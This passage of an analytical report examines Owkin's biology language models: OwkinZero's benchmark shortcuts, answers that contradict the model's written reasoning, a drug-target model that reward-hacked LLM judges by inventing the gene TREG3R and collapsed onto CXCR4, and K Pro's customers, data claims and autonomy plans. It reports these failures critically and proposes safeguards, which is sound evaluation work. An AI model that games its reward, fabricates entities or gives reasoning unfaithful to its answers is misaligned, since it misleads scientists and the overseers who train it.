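The results for tumour and healthy tissue fit this hypothesis. Owkin kept only genes with large differences for that set, so the shortcut doesn't help and the correct answer depends on the direction of the difference. The drug specialist scored 51.9%, and even OwkinZero scored only about 60%. These results don't prove the hypothesis, because the set may be harder for other reasons. A better test would use two genes that both change strongly but in opposite directions, because a model that relied on the shortcut would fall to about 50%.

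Some of the apparent transfer may have nothing to do with biology. The specialist trained on binding sites scored 79.6% on tumour and supporting tissue, and it is hard to see how training on lists of amino acids would help it with breast tumours. Training also rewards valid answers in the right format. Google's medical model MedGemma scored only 38.8% on tumour and healthy tissue, which suggests that some untrained models lost points because their answers were unusable.

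Training can also damage abilities that a model already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. On binding sites, the larger OwkinZero model scored 71.9%, down from its base model's 78.3%, and the smaller one scored 55.5%, down from 70.0%. Yet the specialist trained only on drug effects on pathways rose to 84.4% on the same questions, so mixing the question sets lost a benefit that one of them provided alone. OwkinZero may therefore do worse than an ordinary model on questions unlike those it trained on.

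### Predicting a drug's effect without knowing the drug

Two studies from 2026 found a similar shortcut in tests of how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Tahoe-100M, the dataset behind Owkin's pathway questions, to ask models whether a given drug would change the activity of a given gene in melanoma cells.

They compared the models with a baseline that ignores the drug completely. For each gene, it calculates

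score = (drugs that changed the gene) / (drugs tested on the gene)

using a separate group of drugs. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair with a real change than to one without. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The baseline scored about 0.99 because some genes respond to many drugs and others to hardly any. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, with a standard prompt, scored 0.67.

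Yuan and colleagues then ran a harder test of whether a model can tell which drugs change a given gene. The baseline scores exactly 0.5 on this test because it treats every drug the same. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.49. Two leading specialised models, which had scored about 0.99 on the easier test, scored 0.49 and 0.51.

The language models could still write plausible explanations. One of them, Mistral-7B, predicted a change for 92% of the pairs it answered, but only 29% had changed. A language model can nearly always generate some route by which a drug might affect a gene. Showing the models similar drugs that had and hadn't changed the same gene helped, but GPT-5.4 mini still reached only 0.56 on the harder test. A simple vote among the similar drugs, without a language model, scored 0.57.

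*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for experiments that alter the activity of individual genes. It compares simple statistical models with the average response across all the training experiments. The best model predicted the direction of the 100 strongest changes only 2.3 percentage points better than the average did in one cell type, and had no detectable advantage in another.

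Neither study tested OwkinZero. Owkin's pathway questions also differ, because the model chooses between two pathways that were both absent from its training data. But Bigaud and colleagues report no baseline that ignores the drug, so OwkinZero's 78.3% doesn't establish that it can distinguish the effects of different drugs. Owkin could check by removing the drug's name from each question. If the score barely fell, the model would mostly be predicting which pathways respond to drugs in general.

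### Newer models and outside tests

The models that OwkinZero beat date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and one of them, o3-mini, was among OpenAI's smaller models even then. No published test seems to compare OwkinZero with a model from 2026, and Owkin's later study with PharmacoDB gave no scores.

*LifeSciBench*, the closest thing to a current ranking, does not include OwkinZero. In it, Liu, Ho and colleagues tested five newer models on 750 tasks written by scientists with industry experience. An answer passed if it earned at least 70% of the points in a marking scheme. OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, did best, passing 36.1% of the tasks, while the general model GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. This suggests that specialised models can still have an advantage, although OpenAI created both the benchmark and GPT-Rosalind.

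One of these tasks is to use spatial gene-activity data from a cervical tumour to identify the one or two most promising targeted treatments. This is much closer to what K Pro's customers do than choosing between two genes. Owkin doesn't appear to have published results for OwkinZero on open-ended tasks like this, or on any benchmark it didn't build.

Other researchers have also had success with reinforcement learning on biology questions. In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) trained a model the same size as the smaller OwkinZero on questions drawn from research papers, and it improved on its base model by 9.12% on biology benchmarks. The smaller OwkinZero improved by 27% in relative terms, but mostly on the kinds of questions it had practised on, and it got worse on the one set it hadn't practised on.

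Owkin might have done better with a different training schedule. Fesser and colleagues found that a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped, as did having the model read general biology text first. The biology text might be worth trying for the gene features questions if the model lacks the necessary facts. But Fesser and colleagues checked only final answers and acknowledge that they can't fully separate real reasoning from shortcuts.

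### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Bigaud and colleagues tested whether the model's reasoning was consistent with its answers. They gave a second language model, the judge, only the text that the first model had written before its final answer, and asked it which option the text supported. The reasoning counted as consistent if the judge's option matched the first model's choice.

Specialist models became more accurate on their own question sets, and their reasoning stayed highly consistent with their answers. The OwkinZero models, trained on a mixture of sets, were more accurate overall but often much less consistent than the Qwen3 models they started from. The paper charts these changes but doesn't state how often reasoning and answer disagreed.

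In one example, the model was asked whether blocking the protein CHEK1 would change the activity of the gene AURKA. It wrote that there was no direct evidence of a link and concluded, "So the answer would be B, No," but then answered A, yes. That answer was apparently correct, since Bigaud and colleagues use the example to illustrate right answers with contradictory reasoning.

Owkin's training method does nothing to prevent this, and would have given a response like this one full marks. If the model can pick the right option from cues in the question, its answer may not depend on its written reasoning at all.

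A model could also pass the consistency test every time by choosing an option first and then writing a convincing argument for it. Because there are only two options, a judge that guessed would agree with the model about half the time. A stricter test would be to reverse a key fact in the reasoning and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Can a language model judge the reasoning?

In a second experiment, a judge compared a trained model's reasoning on a question with its base model's and picked the better one, repeating each comparison five times. Specialists that became more accurate also tended to write reasoning that the judge preferred. For the mixed-task models, higher accuracy didn't seem to bring better reasoning.

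Bigaud and colleagues call this evidence "anecdotal" and ask whether a model that can't answer a question can judge another model's answer to it. Their concern is reasonable, because the judges were models of around 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B did little better than guessing on several of the question sets. The judges also seemed to favour confident writing over text containing words like "maybe" and "perhaps", which is unhelpful in biology, where the honest answer is often uncertain.

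Better explanations don't always come with more accurate predictions in commercial models either. In *ToxReason* (2026), a test of whether models can predict and explain the toxic effects of chemicals, GPT-5.1 gave the best explanations of any model but made the least accurate predictions of the closed models, scoring 60.1%.

*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) checks reasoning without relying on a judge's opinion. It asks models about immune cells in tumour images and compares the numbers in their intermediate steps with measurements of the actual cells. Owkin could try something similar, because it has the gene measurements behind many of its questions. If OwkinZero wrote that a gene was very active in the supporting tissue, a program could check that claim against the measurements.

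This check requires access to a model's reasoning. Owkin can read everything OwkinZero writes, but the commercial models hide their reasoning, so the researchers couldn't apply the check to them. Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 5 also rejected the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Using OwkinZero's reasoning in practice

A scientist who relied on the reasoning in the CHEK1 example would have reached the wrong conclusion. In other cases, fluent reasoning that agrees with the answer could make a mistake look well supported. It is safer to treat the answer as a prediction and the reasoning as claims to check. A contradiction between the two is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the answer is wrong.

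The model's record on similar questions is more informative. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) recommends that descriptions of biology models include a "knowledge boundary", the range of inputs, tasks and conditions over which the model is reliable. It also warns that a good test score may come from a shortcut that happens to work on that test. OwkinZero's published results support using it, at most, for questions very similar to those in the sets where it did better, and they give no reason to trust it on gene features.

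Even a good score on two-option questions can be misleading in a real search, where most candidates are unsuitable. Suppose a scientist asks OwkinZero about 1,000 proteins, of which 50 are suitable antibody targets. If the model is right 81.5% of the time for both suitable and unsuitable proteins, it will correctly label about 41 of the 50 as suitable, but it will also wrongly label about 176 of the other 950 as suitable. Only 19% of the 217 proteins it labels suitable will actually be so. The model can write a plausible case for any of the 217, so the scientist would need evidence from outside the model to identify the 41.

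## What happened when Owkin trained a model to propose new drug targets?

Owkin trained a small language model to propose targets for cancer drugs, and in three hours its average score rose by about a third, overtaking GPT-5's. But the score was the same reward used to train the model, and Owkin has published no independent test of the proposed targets.

This model is separate from OwkinZero, whose training questions all had known answers. Nobody knows in advance which untried protein will lead to a good drug. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can often check a proposed solution in mathematics at almost no cost. But a biomedical test is slow and expensive, and usually settles only part of the question. Owkin therefore had other language models score the proposals.

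Owkin described the experiment in an undated blog post. The post cites a preprint from January 2026 and was online by July. There seems to be no fuller paper, so the judges' instructions and the number of questions are unknown.

### Five AI judges

Owkin started with Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size as the smaller OwkinZero. For each question, the model wrote a proposal that named a target, explained the biology, and described the patients and experiments. Five judges then scored it, each on one criterion:

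- **Novelty:** whether the idea resembles existing work.
- **Scientific rationale:** how strong the biological argument and genetic evidence are.
- **Druggability:** whether a drug could act on the protein, given where in the cell it sits.
- **Clinical feasibility:** how quickly a treatment could get from preclinical tests to approval.
- **Revenue potential:** how large the market is and how much competition there is.

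All five judges could search the web. Owkin compared leading models for the job, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but didn't say which it chose.

Owkin combined the five scores into one reward and trained the model with GRPO, which makes the model more likely to generate the proposals that scored better for a given question. The training used Nvidia's NeMo RL and a companion library, NeMo Gym. It ran for 60 steps on two H200 chips and used about 4% of the chip time that the larger OwkinZero needed, not counting the computation for running the judges.

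Owkin didn't explain how it combined the scores, which could make a big difference. In a simple average, a proposal with 0.2 for scientific rationale and 0.9 for the other four scores would get 0.76. It would rank above a proposal with 0.7 on all five, even though its biology was much weaker.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Owkin looked for models to act as judges that gave the same idea similar scores each time and whose scores separated good ideas from exceptional ones. The models were consistent on druggability and revenue but noisier on novelty and clinical feasibility. Owkin didn't say how they did on scientific rationale, arguably the most important criterion.

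The pattern makes sense because a web search can show where a protein sits in the cell or which rival drugs are on the market, but it can't easily show that an idea is new.

Consistency is also a weak test, because a judge that always gave the same wrong score would pass. Owkin's biomedical experts helped design the rewards, but Owkin didn't report how often the judges agreed with the experts.

Other research suggests that AI judges may agree poorly with scientists. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own recent papers. Three AI judges then rated the ideas using the same instructions. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any criterion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best of the three could search the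 web, like Owkin's judges. All the existing automated methods did about as well as chance at picking the more novel of two ideas.

Owkin's judges may be better because its experts worked on them for this specific task, but tuning a judge can give false confidence in it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, describes a judge for software projects that agreed with people 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

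A more promising approach is to train the judge on experts' ratings. Bao and colleagues did this with a Qwen3 model, and their biology version picked the more novel idea 69% of the time.

### The same target for every cancer

After one pass through the training questions, Owkin's model was proposing CXCR4 for every type of cancer. CXCR4 is a protein on the surface of cells that helps them move around the body. Owkin didn't explain why, but a proposal to target CXCR4 could get decent scores for rationale and druggability in almost any cancer. Many kinds of tumour have the protein, and doctors already use a drug that blocks it, plerixafor, to collect stem cells for transplants.

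If each judge saw only one proposal at a time, none could have detected the repetition. *HypoEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to find new cancer uses for existing drugs, instructs its judge to mark down any mechanism that applies equally to every tumour type. A similar instruction might have helped here.

Reinforcement learning can cause this sort of collapse even when several answers are equally good. Suppose the model proposes target A 30% of the time and target B 10% of the time, and both score equally well. A comes up three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as often. Its lead grows until B hardly ever appears. The model also uses the same parameters for every cancer, so a preference for a target that it learns on one cancer can spread to the others.

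Owkin blamed a lack of diversity among the proposals the model generated during training. Sinha, Liu and Elango (2026) instead trace the problem to the training objective. They propose dividing each reward by the probability of the answer, so that A's reward is divided by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. This cancels the advantage A gets from appearing more often. In their tests on reasoning and molecule generation, it reduced the collapse without hurting performance.

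Owkin's solution was to restore the KL penalty, which it had dropped for OwkinZero. In theory, the best strategy under this penalty is to propose each target *x* with a probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where p₀ is its probability in the original model, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A and B have the same reward, so they stay at three to one and B survives. A target with a higher reward still becomes more common.

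The penalty also preserves the original model's tendencies, including any bias toward targets already popular in the scientific literature. Owkin said it kept the model's original diversity, but didn't report how many different targets the model proposed before and after the change.

### The gene that didn't exist

In another early experiment, the model suggested treating liver cancer with an antibody that would carry a toxic drug to cells with TREG3R. Its biological explanation was convincing, but no such gene exists. The name looks plausible because "Treg" is the usual abbreviation for regulatory T cells, which hold back the immune system.

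TREG3R, a gene that doesn't exist, got a high novelty score, presumably because there was no published research on it. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. It doesn't require any intent to cheat, because training makes invented genes more likely if they earn points.

Owkin then added a program that checks each proposal before the judges see it. The program looks up the target in tables of known genes and checks whether the proposal fits the question. A proposal that fails either test gets a reward of zero.

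The gene check is a good way to catch invented genes because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it can't catch a false claim about a real gene. If the model wrongly wrote that liver tumours make large amounts of a real protein, the proposal would pass, and the judges would have to spot the mistake.

The check also leaves the original incentive in place, because a real gene that hardly anyone has studied could still score well for novelty. Such a gene might be a genuine opportunity, or researchers might have tested it, found nothing and never published the result.

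A strict check could also reject good ideas, because many genes have more than one name. Owkin warns K Pro users that a search for VISTA, a well-known immune target, can fail because the data list it under its official name, VSIR. Owkin didn't say whether the check for the new model recognises alternative names.

### What the higher score means

On questions held back from training, the model's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.63, while GPT-5 scored 0.57. Owkin calls this score the "average reward", so it is the same measure the model learned to maximise.

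The model had therefore learned something that worked on new questions, but it could have learned how to get high scores from these particular judges. The paper on self-improving agents describes a change in wording that raised a judge's score without adding any meaning. GPT-5 hadn't been trained to score well with Owkin's judges, so its lower score doesn't show that its ideas were worse.

The gene check could also explain much of the improvement. Suppose the original model's valid proposals already averaged 0.63, but a quarter of all its proposals failed the check and scored zero. Its overall average would be 0.75 × 0.63 ≈ 0.47, the average Owkin reported. Training could then have produced the whole gain by teaching the model to name real genes and stick to the question, without improving its ideas. Owkin could rule this out by publishing the failure rates and the five separate scores.

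Owkin interprets the results as showing that the model moved from generic suggestions to specific targets that its scientists could take into the laboratory. But it gave no examples of these, and the only targets it named from the experiment were the two failures, CXCR4 and TREG3R. It also didn't report how much the scores varied, so it isn't clear whether the lead of 0.06 over GPT-5 is larger than the noise in the judging.

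### What would be better evidence?

The easiest improvement would be to use a judge that played no part in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate model this way to check how often answers that score well on the training reward are exploiting it. This wouldn't be enough on its own, though, because a second language model could share the first one's blind spots.

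Owkin could also ask experts to rate a mix of proposals from the original model, the trained model and GPT-5, without telling them which model produced each one. According to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), Google had experts assess hypotheses from its Co-Scientist system, and researchers tested some of the system's drug suggestions in the laboratory. Owkin would need a fairly large panel, because experts often disagree. They may also undervalue unusual ideas, since Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred ideas similar to their own.

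Another option is to test whether the model can pick targets that later reach clinical trials. Owkin tested whether an earlier system, Discovery AI, could find the targets of drugs already in Phase 2 trials, and reported that it was 2.8 times as effective as Open Targets. That is at least an external benchmark, but it rewards a model for finding targets that other companies have already found. A language model's training data may also have included information about those drugs. A fair test would use only targets that entered trials after the training data ended.

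Laboratory experiments would be more convincing. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's ideas for breast cancer treatment this way in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*. Experiments on cells can show that blocking a target slows a tumour's growth, but only clinical trials, which take years, can show that a drug is safe or helps patients.

### Owkin's next step

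Owkin plans to have coding agents test each new idea on patient data. An agent would write and run a statistical analysis, for example to check whether a proposed target is more active in tumours than in healthy tissue. Jonas Béal, Owkin's head of product, told R&D World that ideas are fairly easy to come up with and that the bottleneck is validating them (*Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved*). Checking patient data is faster and cheaper than a laboratory experiment, and Béal said that Owkin usually tries to do both.

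This would be a big improvement on asking a judge whether an idea sounds right, but it could create a new kind of reward hacking. If an agent earns a reward for finding evidence, it may keep trying analyses until one supports its idea by chance, as a researcher can with Pathology Explorer. Owkin could reduce this risk by holding back some patients' data for a final test.

Another safeguard is a randomised negative control, which can reveal whether a system also finds patterns where there shouldn't be any. *OpenScientist*'s developers included one when they tested the open-source research agent's hypotheses on data from patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

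Even a real pattern in patient data may not show what causes the disease. In February 2026, *Teaching AI with reinforcement learning in a biology video game* described a separate Owkin experiment on this problem. The model has to trace widespread changes in a simulated gene network back to the one disturbance that started them. Owkin knows the right answer because the network is artificial, but real networks are far more complicated.

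Owkin didn't mention the target-proposing model in its June 2026 update on its work with Nvidia, and there is no public sign that any of the model's proposals has been tested in a laboratory.

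## Who uses K Pro, and how far is it from an autonomous AI scientist?

Four large drug companies have licensed K Pro, and several hospitals and research institutions have agreed to use or test it. None of them appears to have published results showing how much it helps. K Pro can plan and run an analysis of existing data, but people still choose the questions and have to check the answers. No drug that K Pro found appears to have reached a clinical trial.

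### How K Pro answers a question

One of Owkin's worked examples is a request for the best targets in bladder cancer for an antibody–drug conjugate. This is an antibody that delivers an attached toxic drug to cancer cells by binding to a protein on their surface.

K Pro's general-purpose language model first identifies what the researcher wants and what a good answer requires. The target has to be on the cell surface and common in bladder tumours, but rare in essential healthy tissues, which the drug would otherwise damage. It should also be on most cells in each tumour, because cells without it could survive treatment.

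The model then checks these conditions by calling tools that compare gene activity in tumours from TCGA and MOSAIC with that in healthy tissue from GTEx, a public collection. Some of these drugs leak out of the cells they enter and kill neighbouring cells, so a target that only some cancer cells have can still work if those cells are spread through the tumour. MOSAIC's maps help to assess this spread, and Owkin has developed a score for it.

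Finally, K Pro assembles a ranked list of targets, with charts and the evidence for each. If the researcher asks, it adds information about competing drugs, trials and patents.

Other tools search more than 30 million abstracts of medical papers, look up facts about a gene, or run new code in an isolated workspace. Researchers can also save a series of steps as a "skill", which K Pro follows the same way each time. According to Owkin's *The best scientific methods, encoded and ready to run*, the skills come from the company's own scientists, outside experts and customers.

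This is a sensible way to narrow down a long list of genes, and a researcher can check each condition separately. But the data in the example measure gene activity, which doesn't always match the level of the protein the antibody binds to, so a high-ranking target would still need laboratory tests. Owkin's examples also often use NECTIN4, which is already the target of an approved bladder cancer drug. Ranking it near the top would show that the method is reasonable, but it wouldn't be a discovery.

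### Where OwkinZero fits

When Owkin launched K Pro in October 2025, it said OwkinZero was at the product's core. The current documentation describes a smaller role for OwkinZero, as a specialist model that K Pro's skills can call. It isn't on the list of agents and tools in the free version.

The general-purpose model does most of the planning. Owkin warns in its *FAQ* that replacing this model means rewriting the instructions K Pro gives it and testing the results again. But relying on a general-purpose model also lets K Pro improve whenever a better one comes out, a benefit that rivals such as Claude Science share.

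According to the documentation, Owkin trained OwkinZero on about 10 million questions and answers, but Owkin's product page lists only 300,000 questions. The larger figure may be for the newer version Owkin announced with Nvidia, but Owkin doesn't appear to have published test results for a model trained on that many questions.

### Common mistakes

Owkin based its advice to users on more than 500 real interactions with K Pro. In one common failure it describes, a user asked which cells make the most CD137, an immune protein, without naming a cancer, and K Pro answered with data from brain tumours. In another, K Pro ran out of time because the user asked for ten genes in one chart.

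Owkin advises users to specify the official gene name, dataset, level of detail, chart type and statistical test. This is good advice, but it leaves a lot of the scientific work to the user, whereas a human colleague would probably have asked which cancer the user meant.

Some of Owkin's sample requests are also questionable. One asks K Pro to find genes linked to immunotherapy response in TCGA's kidney cancer patients, although TCGA doesn't record how patients responded to immunotherapy. K Pro should point this out, but the guide says it will return a list of candidate genes.

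The first request Owkin suggests to new users is to list the genes that are more active in MOSAIC's bladder tumours than in TCGA's. Different laboratories processed the two sets of tumours, so some of the differences could come from laboratory methods rather than biology.

### What do the hospital and patient numbers count?

In January 2026, Owkin described its network as "over 800 hospitals from 104 healthcare centers". This most likely means that Owkin had agreements with 104 organisations, which together ran more than 800 hospitals. One of its partners, the Paris public hospital system, runs dozens. Owkin's *Access deep patient data* fits this reading, because it reports direct partnerships with just over 100 hospitals in 14 countries.

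The patient numbers vary much more:

| Owkin page | Institutions | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| K Pro documentation | 104 hospitals, or 164 institutions in another passage | 1.2 million "characterized" |
| Vision page | 840 institutions | 3 million "characterised" |
| Patient data page | 166 partner institutions | 24.5 million "represented" |
| Homepage | 840 hospitals | 25 million |

Growth can explain some of the differences, but not a twentyfold range. Owkin doesn't define "represented", but the word probably covers everyone whose records a partner holds and might be able to share for a suitable project. The ready-made cohorts shown on the same page are far smaller, from 17 patients with gastric cancer to 375 with a type of lymphoma. MOSAIC's 2,600 patients are about 0.01% of the 24.5 million.

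Owkin's *We are tackling the most pressing questions in Medicine* says its AI "learns from" 25 million patients' data. This is hard to believe, because none of Owkin's published models used data from anywhere near that many patients. HistoPLUS, for example, was trained on public TCGA slides to classify cells.

### What MOSAIC adds

MOSAIC is small next to these totals, but it has much more information about each patient. Owkin and its partners combine slides, DNA sequencing and medical records with gene activity measured across the whole sample, in single cells and by position in the tumour. Owkin argues that researchers can use data from 200 patients in its network to answer questions they couldn't answer with data from 10,000 others.

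That is true of some questions. For the antibody–drug conjugate, even 10,000 whole-sample measurements wouldn't show whether the cells with the target are next to the cells without it.

A small cohort is especially likely to miss rare features. The free version of K Pro has MOSAIC data on only 15 bladder cancer patients. If none of them had a certain feature, up to 18% of similar patients could still have it, at 95% confidence. If none of the 265 patients in Owkin's full bladder cohort had it, that limit would be about 1%. But researchers often need to divide a cohort by treatment, tumour stage and response, which can leave only a few patients in each group.

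### Patient data or laboratory data?

Owkin's main argument for patient data is that drugs have to work in people. Cancer cells in a dish have no immune system or blood supply, and they may have changed over years of growth in the laboratory. Patient records also show who responded to a treatment and who relapsed, which an experiment on cells can only suggest.

The advantage of an experiment is that scientists control what changes. They can switch off a gene in half of the cells and leave the others alone, so a difference between the two groups probably comes from the gene. Doctors in a hospital choose treatments according to how ill each patient is, so a good drug can look harmful if it goes mostly to the sickest patients.

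Suppose a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both early and advanced cancer, but doctors mostly give it to patients with advanced disease:

| | Early cancer | Advanced cancer | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 16 of 20 survive (80%) | 24 of 80 survive (30%) | 40 of 100 survive |
| Without the drug | 56 of 80 survive (70%) | 4 of 20 survive (20%) | 60 of 100 survive |

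Overall, the patients who got the drug did much worse. An analyst can correct for this by comparing patients at the same stage, but only if the records include the stage. Doctors also consider things that may not be in the data, such as how frail a patient seems.

Owkin criticises most other large patient datasets as "associative, not causative". Its own data have the same weakness, because they also mostly record what happened to patients in ordinary care. More detailed records make it easier to correct for differences between patients, but they are still observational rather than experimental.

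The data are also uneven. All six ready-made cohorts Owkin displays include European patients, and only one also includes patients from North America. The partners are mostly academic hospitals, which tend to see more difficult cases. Owkin has started to address the geographic gap through a partnership with Omics Bank for data from "historically underrepresented regions", which it announced in *Global AI Impact Summit 2026, India* (2026).

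It is probably best to use both kinds of data, drawing ideas from patient data and testing them in experiments. Owkin seems to agree, since it now has a laboratory for testing ideas on organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from human cells. It also keeps access to some patients' samples so that scientists can take new measurements later.

### Who controls the patient data?

Hospitals replace each patient's name with a code before Owkin gets the data, and only the hospital keeps the key. Owkin's *Patient information* adds that data from European hospitals stay on servers in Europe, and most North American data stay in North America. But Owkin can transfer European data elsewhere, with legal safeguards, if its research requires it.

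Coded data still count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, so Owkin needs a legal basis for using them. In the projects where Owkin states its basis, it cites its "legitimate interest" in the research rather than each patient's consent. Hospitals may also have asked for consent when they collected the samples.

Patients can object to the use of their data or ask Owkin to delete them. But Owkin warns that these rights may be limited once it has used the data to train or test a model, or an AI agent has used them to answer a question. This is partly unavoidable, because removing one patient's influence from a trained model is difficult. Patients who want to object should therefore do so early, although many may not know that Owkin has their data.

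### The drug companies

Owkin's customers signed up for quite different things:

- **AstraZeneca** took a three-year licence in May 2026. Owkin (2026) will build agents that help the drugmaker follow its competitors.
- **Sanofi**, which is also an investor in Owkin, signed a five-year agreement in June, also for custom agents.
- **Boehringer Ingelheim** licensed K Pro and patient data on 2 September, for research on cancer and immune diseases. Owkin (2026) will supply existing cancer data and generate new immunology data.
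- **Servier** licensed K Pro and patient data for cancer research on 11 September, as Owkin (2026) announced.

pharmaphorum's *Boehringer signs AI drug discovery deal with Owkin* (2026) reports that Boehringer had tried Owkin's work in a pilot the year before and didn't disclose what it would pay. Pascal Weinberger, Owkin's co-chief executive, said that more partnerships would follow soon.

Boehringer's decision to take a new licence after its pilot is the best sign that customers find Owkin useful, because Boehringer had already seen what Owkin could do. But the pilot used MOSAIC to study one gene target, and the new licence includes patient data, so Boehringer may have wanted the data more than the AI. AstraZeneca's agents are for business intelligence, so that deal is little evidence of whether K Pro can do biology.

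Earlier work with these companies is also not evidence about K Pro, although it is easy to mistake for it. In the AstraZeneca announcement, Owkin cited a test that checks breast cancer slides for signs of inherited BRCA mutations. At 93% sensitivity, it ruled out about 40% of the patients unlikely to have a mutation and missed about 7% of those who had one. This result was measured, but the test is a separate product that now belongs to Waiv.

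Owkin had earlier identified groups of patients for Servier who might benefit from a treatment. Servier planned to check these groups against data from an existing Phase 2 trial, but there is no sign that it has published the outcome.

Owkin says K Pro cut the company's own search for drug targets from more than 12 months to three, and that a first report on a target takes hours instead of two to four weeks. These savings are plausible, since much of the work is finding data and making charts. But Owkin doesn't say how it measured them or whether the faster work was as accurate.

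### Hospitals, universities and Estonia

The agreements with public institutions range from access to a free product to a real test:

| Date | Partner | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Medical University of Vienna and University Hospital Vienna | Use Owkin K, an earlier name for the product, in research on bladder cancer |
| December 2025 | Université Paris-Saclay | Give staff and students K Pro Free, with training; two years, not binding |
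| March 2026 | NHS Lothian, a Scottish health board | Give Owkin access to tissue images without patients' names |
| July 2026 | Gustave Roussy, a cancer centre near Paris | Test K Pro in clinical work and research |
| September 2026 | Metrosert, Estonia's state-owned research organisation | Evaluate K Pro on selected Estonian health data |

Under the Vienna agreement, Owkin planned to keep training its language model on feedback from the hospital's experts, according to MedUni Vienna's *Owkin and The Comprehensive Cancer Center of the Medical University of Vienna* (2025). More than a year later, neither side seems to have reported how the model changed or what the researchers found.

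The Paris-Saclay agreement mainly adds workshops and events, since academics could already use K Pro Free. Université Paris-Saclay (2025) repeated Owkin's claim that the tool can make some research tasks 20 times faster, but didn't report a test of its own.

NHS Lothian supplies data to Owkin but is not a K Pro customer. According to ACCORD's *NHS Lothian joins Owkin’s data network with multi-year partnership*, Owkin will use NHS Lothian's images to look for drug candidates and develop diagnostic tools.

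In Estonia, approved researchers will use K Pro inside the country's secure computing systems, so sensitive records don't have to leave them. Owkin and Metrosert announced the project on 29 September, so it is too early to expect results.

The Gustave Roussy test is the most important of these. It will start with the hospital's molecular tumour board, specialists who try to match each patient's treatment to the tumour's molecular features. K Pro will look for relevant evidence and help interpret complicated test results. The hospital will also use K Pro on data from its research programmes to see whether it finds anything ordinary software misses.

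Owkin (2026) announced that both sides intend to publish what they learn, but they haven't said how many patients they will include, what they will measure or when they expect to finish. A good study would have the board review some cases with K Pro and similar cases without it, then ask outside experts to judge the recommendations without knowing which were which. Outside experts would be especially useful because Gustave Roussy is one of the hospitals behind MOSAIC. The study should also count harmful suggestions as well as the time saved.

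Other AI systems for research already have published results. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), experts assessed OpenScientist in five case studies. In one, the system built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data it hadn't seen. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, reported in August that its AutoDiscovery system had helped a hospital find and validate an immune signal in a type of breast cancer. Owkin could do similar studies with K Pro, and it has more patient data to use.

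### What is biological artificial superintelligence?

Owkin's long-term goal is an "autonomous, self-improving AI Scientist that exceeds human performance across every life science domain". Owkin's *We are building biological artificial superintelligence* adds that this system should be able to run large parts of drug discovery by itself. In its FAQ, Owkin describes the same goal more modestly, as a way to increase what people can do without replacing their judgement.

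The company has set out three stages:

| Stage | Owkin's plan | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Today: "co-piloted" | K Pro helps drug companies choose targets, plan trials and make business decisions | Four large customers, but no published evidence of better decisions |
| "Tomorrow": "semi-autonomous" | The system also works in hospitals and produces inventions that Owkin owns | Hospital tests have begun or are planned, with no published results |
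| 2030: "autonomous" | The system works throughout drug companies and hospitals, holds its own patents and other intellectual property, and designs most new drugs | No sign of a drug found by K Pro in a clinical trial |

Owkin's use of "autonomous" is confusing. On this roadmap K Pro is only a co-pilot, but on the homepage it is already "our autonomous AI scientist". The documentation calls running a saved skill "semi-autonomous" and uses "broad autonomous campaigns" for sending several agents to test different ideas at once.

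The documentation uses "autonomous" to describe how many steps K Pro can take without a person. A campaign could save a team a lot of work, but someone still has to choose the ideas or the goal and decide what to do with the reports. The 2030 system would make many of those decisions itself.

K Pro is also not yet self-improving in a strong sense. Owkin says findings from its laboratory go back into K Pro as reusable workflows. This could make K Pro more useful over time, but it is more like expanding a manual than an AI redesigning itself.

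K Pro's reasoning may improve quickly, since Owkin can replace its general model with a stronger one. The experiments and clinical trials will be harder to speed up. For Owkin's system to design most new drugs by 2030, most of the drug industry would also have to use it, or Owkin would have to produce more drugs than the rest of the industry. Neither seems likely in four years.

### Did AI find OKN4395?

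Owkin licensed OKN4395, a drug now in clinical trials, from the drug company Idorsia in 2024. Owkin's AI didn't discover the molecule. It was already "clinic-ready" when Owkin licensed it, according to *Owkin Unveils AI-Driven Oncology and Immunology Pipeline* (2024). Epkin, an Owkin affiliate, now sponsors the trial.

The drug blocks EP2 and EP4, two receptors for a hormone-like substance that can help tumours suppress the immune system. Owkin presented it as part of an "AI-driven" pipeline. AI may have helped the company choose the drug or decide which patients to treat. Both decisions matter, and the choice of patients matters because many drugs fail from being tested on the wrong ones.

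A successful trial would therefore be good evidence for the molecule. It would support Owkin's AI only if the company could show that the AI had chosen patients who did better than others would have. K Pro can't have influenced the original deal, because Owkin launched K Pro more than a year later.

### Oversight now and with more autonomy

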